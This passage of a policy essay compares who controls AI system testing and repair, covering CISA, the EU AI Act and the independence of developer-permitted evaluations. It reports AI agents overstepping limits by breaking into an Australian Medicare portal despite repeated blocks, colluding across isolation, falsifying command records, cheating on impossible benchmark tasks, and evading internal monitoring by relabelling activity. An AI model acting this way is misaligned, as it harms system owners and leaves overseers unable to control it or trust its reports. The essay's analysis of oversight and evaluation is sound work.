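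Even after a developer releases a model, the hospital's director must decide separately whether to connect it to patients' records. She can decide well only if the model company tells her about open findings that affect her assistant. If she accepts the risk, she should record the weakness, the measured success rate of attacks that exploit it, the temporary protections and the date her acceptance expires. The person who signs should not be the one whose project would suffer from a delay.

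She has no good reason to accept the access flaw, because her own staff can repair it. Once the assistant can open only the logged-in patient's records and can't cancel a visit without confirmation, she could reasonably keep it running while the model company works on a fix for buried instructions.

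## The owner's control compared with government infrastructure

The hospital's director can choose to leave a weakness unrepaired because she controls the assistant. Control over a system consists of five powers: to permit a test, refuse one, stop one in progress, repair the system, and decide what the public learns about the results. A private owner may share these powers, as the hospital does with its two suppliers. A government department may share them with ministers and other departments, and US federal agencies cannot refuse some tests.

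### Who holds each power

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the security of US federal civilian agencies, such as those that collect taxes or pay benefits. CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) explains that these agencies manage their own systems by law, while CISA acts as a backstop when someone reports a flaw to an agency without result.

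| Power | A company's AI system | A US federal civilian network |
|---|---|---|
| Permit a test | Each company involved, for the parts it controls | The agency, which must also let the public test its internet-facing systems |
| Refuse a test | Each company, for the parts it controls | The agency, but it cannot keep out CISA or close its disclosure policy to the public |
| Stop a test | Each company, for the parts it controls | The agency, except for CISA's own searches |
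| Repair the system | Whichever company controls the faulty part, at its own pace unless a contract sets a date | The agency, to deadlines set by CISA; suppliers, for faults in their products |
| Decide what is published | Mostly the owner, through its contract with the testers | The agency can ask outside researchers to wait, but cannot forbid them to publish |

### What CISA may do without an agency's consent

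CISA's powers come from section 3553 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, which assigns them to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees CISA. They include hunting for threats and vulnerabilities in federal systems "with or without advance notice to or authorization from agencies". If the model company searched the hospital's message store without the hospital's authorization, it would be breaking in.

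Congress added this power in 2021. Until then, CISA could hunt only on networks whose owners had invited it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Jim Langevin, then a member of Congress, explained that few agencies wanted to invite CISA because they would look bad if it found something. A private owner can refuse a test for the same reason, and usually nobody can overrule the refusal.

The provision clearly covers searching for weaknesses, but it may not let CISA stage a disruptive attack against an agency's wishes, because the statute lists "targeted operational evaluations" separately, as a form of assistance. The hunting power also excludes national security systems and the most sensitive systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

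CISA can also give agencies orders. A binding operational directive sets standing rules, though the White House budget office can revise or repeal one that conflicts with its policies. An emergency directive responds to a substantial threat and can require an agency to take any lawful action over how a system operates, even if a contractor runs it for the agency. The Secretary of Homeland Security must give reasons for the order, choose the least intrusive means and keep the order in force for the shortest practicable time.

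### Permission for strangers

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) requires every federal civilian agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that authorises the general public to test its systems. An agency may not limit testing to researchers it has vetted or to US citizens. It must accept anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith testing. Agencies could start with a single system, but by 2 September 2022 their policies had to cover all their internet-accessible systems, including any exposed by accident.

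No comparable order applies to US companies in general, and few of the largest appear to offer a full safe harbour voluntarily.

Under the directive, an agency may also ask a researcher to give it a reasonable, limited time to respond, but may not otherwise try to stop the researcher from telling others about a flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in a federal website is therefore freer to publish than an assessor under contract to OpenAI, who needs the company's approval.

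Agencies do keep some discretion. They decide which testing methods to allow, so a policy can cover a system and still permit very little testing. They also decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Longpre and colleagues criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving.

### Repair deadlines

For years, CISA gave agencies fixed deadlines for repairing security flaws. A 2019 directive allowed 15 days for critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days for the next most serious. A 2021 directive created a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using and set a repair date for each one.

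On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced both with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to ExecutiveGov, how urgently agencies must repair a flaw now depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give the attacker. Agencies can put off repairing lower-risk flaws. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the repair (CISA, 2026). Agencies had until 7 August to update their policies, and the repair deadlines apply from 7 December.

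These orders are weaker than they sound, because the 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. But agencies do have to report to CISA every quarter how many flaws from their disclosure programmes remain open and how long repairs take, whereas a company that is slow to repair its own product may never have to tell anyone.

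### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

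The agent used the portal's public reporting page to run commands on its server without a password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when it was repeatedly blocked.

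Nobody had asked Services Australia for permission, so those blocks were the only refusal the agent met. The agency's staff had no test dates and no reason to watch the portal that morning, and they did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have been discovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government promised to investigate why its systems had not detected the intrusion.

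There was also no agreed scope, so the owner had no list of what the agent could touch and no log to read afterwards. An authorised tester would have told Services Australia about the test file at the end of the job. Instead, the agency learned of it 12 weeks later, and its staff had to search their own logs to check whether OpenAI's account was complete.

The lack of a contact caused further delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email in a "daily sweep" on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September with help from the agency's penetration testers, and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day.

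The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took at most 54 days to document the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which acted five days later. In OpenAI's defence, it used the address the agency had published for such reports, as a student who found the same flaw would have. But unlike the student, OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own software, and had known about it for a month.

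Kwon told the hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports his apology and a promise to notify affected parties immediately in future. Some evidence suggests that the practice changed. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company had just alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

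If the portal had belonged to a US agency, the agency's disclosure policy would not have excused the agent. Directive 20-01 protects people doing security research in good faith and trying to follow the policy, but this agent broke in to get statistics.

Whether the agent or OpenAI broke Australian law has not been tested. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that no current law was broken, but it also reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

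Neither side had sole control over what the public learned. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government announced the breach and an urgent review on 24 September. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The emails became public two weeks later because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for them. A company's customers rarely have anyone who can make such a request.

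### What slows a government down, and what speeds it up

Shared authority makes it harder to know whose consent is enough. The Coalfire testers, for example, had permission from the state's courts, but a county sheriff rejected it. Information also spreads slowly when authority is shared. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard about OpenAI's email nine days after it was sent.

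Services Australia could still shut down the portal without waiting for them. It did so on the day it confirmed the flaw, half an hour after telling the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency. Shared authority slows a repair much less when one body clearly runs the system and its staff can act before everyone else has been briefed.

Old systems are harder to fix. The portal was a legacy system, and executives at Services Australia were soon discussing how to retire it. The minister asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer open-data site. When the people who wrote a program have left, or its supplier no longer issues patches, the only lasting fix may be to replace the system, which requires funding and often takes years.

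Continuity of service matters because people may have no alternative. Executives discussed the effects of taking the portal offline before agreeing to it. This was an easy case because academics can wait for statistics. It would be much harder to switch off a system that pays pensions, or to let testers attack it while it is running. A private hospital has the same difficulty with its patient records, so the obstacle depends more on what the system does than on who owns it.

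Central authority helps most when an agency would otherwise hesitate. On 31 January 2024, CISA told agencies to disconnect Ivanti's remote-access products by the end of 2 February because attackers were exploiting flaws in them. The agencies had to find other ways for staff to connect, but they did not have to debate whether the disruption was worthwhile. A private company could make the same decision in an hour, or put it off for a month without anyone overruling it.

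CISA can order a government agency to replace old software by a deadline, but that agency still has to find the engineers and money to carry out the order.

### When the government is the tester

Governments have much less control when they want to test a private company's model. In the United States, CAISI works under voluntary agreements with developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI extended these to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements in August 2024, describing them as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements do not give CAISI the power to delay a release or order a repair.

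The UK's AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. The government has signed memoranda of understanding with several developers, but these are statements of intent, and no law requires a developer to hand over a model. Anthropic reportedly released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.

An institute that gets access may still be unable to complete its assessment. AISI found a universal jailbreak in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an opinion piece in an AI policy newsletter. It argues that testing has limited value if the evaluator cannot check the repair and the company has no obligation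 to act on the findings. That argument goes a little far, since the jailbreak might have gone unrepaired without AISI, but OpenAI did decide when testing ended.

Under such agreements, the developer largely keeps all five powers. A government may still be able to act in other ways. The US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June, although CAISI had no right to demand a test of the model. CISA, by contrast, can look for weaknesses on a federal network before anyone decides what to shut down.

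Australia's government plans to go beyond voluntary access by creating a regulator that would evaluate AI models independently and impose significant penalties, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Albanese also promised compulsory reporting of AI breaches, although the review's recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, was only to "consider" it. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

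### What the European Commission can compel

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model if these are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

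The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, and can also request the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are effectively binding, because ignoring one can bring the same fine.

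The Commission's power to evaluate models takes away much of a developer's power to refuse, but it gives the Commission less control than CISA has over a federal network. The Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a period for access, so it cannot search a model unannounced. The developer still runs the machines and has to give evaluators access to them, so a company that would rather pay the fine could keep them out, although it might then lose the European market.

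The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a developer releases a model. It also gives developers until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply with its rules. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little even from a compulsory evaluation.

### An agency that runs a private company's model

Suppose the hospital belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, and used the same appointment assistant built on the same company's model. The department's disclosure policy would have to cover the assistant because patients reach it over the internet. The student who tests hospital websites could then start testing it without contacting anyone first.

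But her permission would not cover the supplier's part of the system. Directive 20-01 advises agencies to work out which components of outside products they can include and to state what is off limits. Like the private hospital, the department has no right to waive the model company's terms.

The department could not keep CISA out of its calendar or message store, but CISA's authority over the model company's servers is much less certain. Its emergency orders can cover systems that another organisation operates on an agency's behalf, but a service sold to thousands of customers does not obviously fit that description. CISA's power over networks also does not guarantee access to models. In April 2026, Transformer relayed reports that CISA had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, while the National Security Agency was using it.

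Responsibility for repairs would also be divided. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies are responsible for vulnerabilities they can control, such as those in a system's settings, and are encouraged to work with suppliers on the rest. The department would have to repair the access flaw in its message store, but it could not retrain the model.

Directive 26-04 does not bind contractors directly. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that agencies must review their contracts to make sure contractors running their systems can help them comply.

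Cloud suppliers face more direct pressure from FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) requires them to follow new repair rules from 7 December 2026, and will revoke the certification of any that still don't after 7 March 2027. It had planned to start in June 2027 and allow a grace period until January 2028, but brought the dates forward because of CISA's directive. A single private hospital could hardly impose such a timetable on a large cloud company, but it may benefit from this one if the company repairs the same service for all its customers.

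These rules suit ordinary software better than models. CISA's catalogue lists specific flaws in specific products, so a model's general tendency to obey buried instructions would not normally have an entry. The supplier also has no patch that would permanently remove this tendency. FedRAMP does allow a supplier to reduce a weakness until attackers can no longer reach it from the internet or automate the attack, but the assistant has to receive patients' messages to be useful. Like the private hospital, the department would have to address this weakness by limiting what the assistant can open or change.

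A private owner cannot always consent and repair more simply than a government. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent within one business day is the best evidence of a private advantage, but OpenAI controlled both the model and the product. The private hospital lacks that control because it depends on two other companies. Services Australia, a government agency, owned its portal outright and switched it off within hours of confirming the flaw.

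Whether a private owner or a government body is easier to get consent from depends on who is asking. A hired team that wants to attack a live system will probably persuade a private owner more quickly, because fewer people have to agree and fewer members of the public depend on the service. A student with no connections will often do better with a US federal agency, which has already been required to give her permission. Repair depends most on how many organisations control the faulty part. Either hospital could close the message store to other patients' sessions this week, but would have to wait for the model company to do anything about buried instructions.

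## Whether a test the owner permits can be independent

An assessment is independent to the extent that its conclusions would have been the same regardless of what the owner hoped to hear. An owner who permits a test usually also controls things like who carries it out and what they may publish. This control does little harm when the hospital tests its own assistant to find out what to fix, since a flattering result would mislead mainly the hospital. It matters more when the model company tells the hospital that outsiders have tested its model, because the company picked those outsiders and the hospital cannot repeat their work.

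### The case for distrust

A sceptic might argue:

1. The public relies on the result because it cannot examine the system itself.
2. The owner chooses the evaluator, the scope, the access and the timing, and often pays.
3. Whoever controls these things can shape the result.

So the result deserves little trust.

The public depends most on a permitted test when outsiders can't check the result themselves. Anyone with an account can attack a released chatbot, so if a developer exaggerates how well its model refuses dangerous requests, an outsider can show that. But without the developer's permission, nobody outside the company can check how it monitors the agents its staff use, or what a model did during training. On those questions, the public has to rely on what the developer and the testers it admits report.

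Developers control much of the arrangements, but not all of them. A government institute has its own budget, and METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for an independent assessment. But even an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure, because the developer can decline to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in October 2026 that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

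The sceptic is also right that an owner's control over a test can shape its result, but this undermines clean reports more than reports of flaws. Suppose half of all assistants have a serious flaw, and a good tester finds 80 per cent of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the assistant has a flaw is about 17 per cent. If owners keep half of the findings out of the published reports, by narrowing the scope or by redaction, that chance rises to about 38 per cent, which is still lower than the 50 per cent the reader started with. A report that does describe a serious flaw is as believable as before, because the owner had no reason to invent one.

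Defenders of permitted tests reply that outsiders seldom get deep access in any other way. Most of the exceptions are slow or recent. The European Commission has had powers to investigate developers only since August 2026. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, but only after somebody has sued. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. Permitted tests are hard to replace, which is a reason to improve their terms, but it doesn't make any particular result more believable.

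### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented case of an owner letting evaluators examine its failure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

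OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed, and the answer was largely yes. The agents were doing exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, and it also spreads the blame beyond OpenAI's model.

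The agreement did not let the team investigate the questions that would have reflected most on the company: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigation also did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had described in a conference talk.

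The team still reported damaging findings within those limits. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own commands, and the team found small tests of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI let the team publish all these findings, so an owner's permission does not guarantee a flattering report. But the intrusion was already public, so OpenAI could no longer have kept it quiet.

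The evidence also came from OpenAI. At first the company supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps, and a two-day visit became six days over three visits. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for omissions, the team picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. The researchers concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

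Any evaluator who depends on the owner for evidence should copy this check. It would expose most careless or selective omissions, but not if the owner had removed the same events from both sets of records. The team could not rule that out because it had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

The team could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, so employee-level access would have made no difference.

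The three researchers also depended, less obviously, on OpenAI's technology. The transcripts were too long for them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with free credits worth about $400,000. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and the researchers admit they might not have noticed if the model had produced deliberately false analysis. They could have reduced this risk by running another developer's open model on OpenAI's machines to check a sample, which would not have required moving the transcripts elsewhere.

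OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The team paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

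The best evidence against independence is a footnote in which the authors say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. The pressure came from wanting access next time, so it required no threat, and METR's refusal of payment did not protect against it. However, a team trying to please OpenAI would be unlikely to have published the footnote.

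OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account also covered events before and after the attack. The outside researchers had not seen it or checked its claims, so a reader who treated the two documents as a pair would trust OpenAI's account too much.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is apt because the agency has its own legal powers, so its future investigations don't depend on an airline's goodwill.

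### Working inside the developer

Embedded assessment is meant to let outsiders see more, and for longer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines how to arrange it. The paper comes from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and the paper's lead author also led the study of access levels.

In METR's first assessment of this kind, in March 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring entirely by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. Someone testing the finished model from outside could not have found this flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

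The GovAI paper breaks the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, the limits placed on those agents, model alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
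| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at set intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them beforehand |
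| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the problem persists |

Most of the recommendations reduce the owner's control over the result. Keeping evaluators present continuously, for example, prevents a developer from inviting them only when it expects good results. It also lets them check whether earlier repairs still work.

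The authors acknowledge that evaluators who share an office with a company for months may adopt its point of view, and suggest that colleagues who are not embedded review the findings. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places the evaluators cannot see. Developers have their own concerns, such as that documents they share could later become evidence in court.

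The paper points to other industries with resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every nuclear power plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff at the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the state, and the companies they inspect cannot remove them over a report they dislike. An evaluator embedded at an AI company may work on site in a similar way, but she is there by invitation, which the company can decline to renew. Giving evaluators the inspectors' working arrangements without their legal standing would improve their access much more than their willingness to publish unfavorable findings.

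CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

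OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary more than ten weeks after the pilot ended. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pilot clearly helped OpenAI. Outsiders can conclude from it that the monitoring had serious gaps in July, but they can't conclude much about whether it still has them.

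### The agreements with outside evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the choice in September 2026, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

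Trust may be harder to earn in this case because Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. A large consultancy can survive losing one contract more easily than a small non-profit can. But a critical report could damage a product that Accenture's own consultants are selling, so Faculty should disclose the partnership in every report and explain how it keeps its assessments separate from the sales work.

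OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators, signed on 16 November, cover tasks that differ more than the shared label suggests:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for success. A further assessment, of the company's monitoring, was only preliminarily agreed.
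- Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results when deciding whether a model is ready for release.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

METR has the most freedom, since it sets its own priorities and decides which experiments to try within the chosen training run and the agreed access. Transluce's planned work on release decisions may be the most valuable to the public because it concerns OpenAI's own judgement, which the Hugging Face investigation had to exclude.

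Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but its work still should not count as an outside check on OpenAI in the way METR's might.

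### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in some detail, and Mowshowitz quotes them. Six people will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detectability. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

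Three of these claims are negative, so a single clear transcript could refute any of them, but confirming any claim of this kind requires very broad access. Apollo's access covers only agreed models, periods and questions. If Apollo finds no subversion in the months it can see, it can report that, but it cannot conclude that OpenAI's models have never attempted any.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It adds that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to Infobae, any follow-up on confidential matters has to go through OpenAI.

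Under the redaction terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. But a finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and an outsider would struggle to tell why it was removed.

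Under the most unusual term, Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in September. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs, but if OpenAI has withheld the logs, Apollo has to ask the company to confirm the engineer's remark. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

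There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an informal remark does not. But the rule gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest for outsiders to obtain. A reader who learns that OpenAI declined an attestation will suspect a problem without knowing how serious it is.

To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. It has also decided to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This may bring in money from investors and customers, but they will expect the business to grow, and the large developers are obvious customers.

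Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of partners, but shares the objection that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The objection seems right for Apollo at least, because an ordinary researcher at OpenAI doesn't need the company to choose which colleagues she may talk to. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

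### Who decides what the public reads

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". The following month, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

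Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

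The companies concede a good deal in these replies. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its discussions, so the description could still be true of some. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block the first reports from its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI's description fits the Hugging Face report well. It does not fit the pilot on OpenAI's monitoring that ended in August, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future, and Apollo's terms suggest that OpenAI has become more open.

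The companies fear that an evaluator who has worked in their offices will take their secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from working at another developer at the same time.

Each of these measures would make the evaluator more dependent. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to an outsider while a colleague from security listens. An evaluator who can serve only one developer at a time loses more if that developer ends the arrangement. Company-owned laptops that never leave the building, as in the OpenAI pilot, protect documents while reducing independence less.

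Some disputes will remain, because the details of how a developer trains a model can be its most valuable secret and can also explain a dangerous behaviour. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact and let the evaluator state whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. The two sides could also name a neutral reviewer, bound to secrecy, to read the disputed passage and rule on it within a few days. This would carry little risk for the developer, which would no longer decide alone what counts as secret.

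### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is for evaluators to state what they could not check. OpenAI itself recommends that an evaluation report state which claim the test was designed to examine. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute proposes disclosure principles for every kind of evaluator that would make their reports easier to compare. A specific statement gives a customer much more information than a general warning about limited access. For example, an evaluator could write, "We asked for transcripts from before June and did not receive them, so we cannot say whether this had happened before."

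Such statements let readers discount a result by roughly the right amount, but they don't supply the missing evidence. They also work only if the evaluator is allowed to say that evidence is missing. An evaluator who can win only one concession from the owner should ask for the right to disclose every refusal and redaction.

Separate funding would remove one way for the owner to influence a test, and the strongest evidence for it comes from outside AI. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat obtained their pollution audits. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their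 measurements. They reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The economists made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the change in funding achieved by itself. METR's experience suggests that changing the funding alone would not be enough, because METR takes no payment and still worried about future access. Random assignment would address that worry better, since a developer could not respond to a harsh report by choosing a more lenient evaluator. It would be harder to arrange in AI, where evaluators are few and their skills differ. Repeating the work would also be harder, because assessing a model's intentions a second time is not as simple as taking a second smoke reading.

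Evaluators can also agree on minimum terms among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. In a later letter on embedded evaluators, the Forum also asks for protection from retaliation. Reuters reports that the letter has more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A shared standard gives an evaluator a reason to refuse bad terms without seeming difficult, but it works only if other evaluators refuse them too, since the developer can otherwise turn to another firm that accepts them.

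Brundage and colleagues propose grading the assurance an audit provides on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies substantially on what the company supplies. At higher levels, evaluators see more of the organisation and rely less on unverified claims, and AAL-4 calls for continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive them. On this scale, the six days at OpenAI belong near the bottom, however skilled the researchers were.

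A grade of this kind would help the hospital, whose director has no time to study redaction terms. If the model company advertised an AAL-1 audit, she would know that the audit's conclusions depended heavily on the company's honesty. But customers may mistake the grade for a measure of the model's safety. A model that did badly in a thorough audit could carry a higher grade than a safer model that had only a superficial check.

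### What the accord and the state bills require

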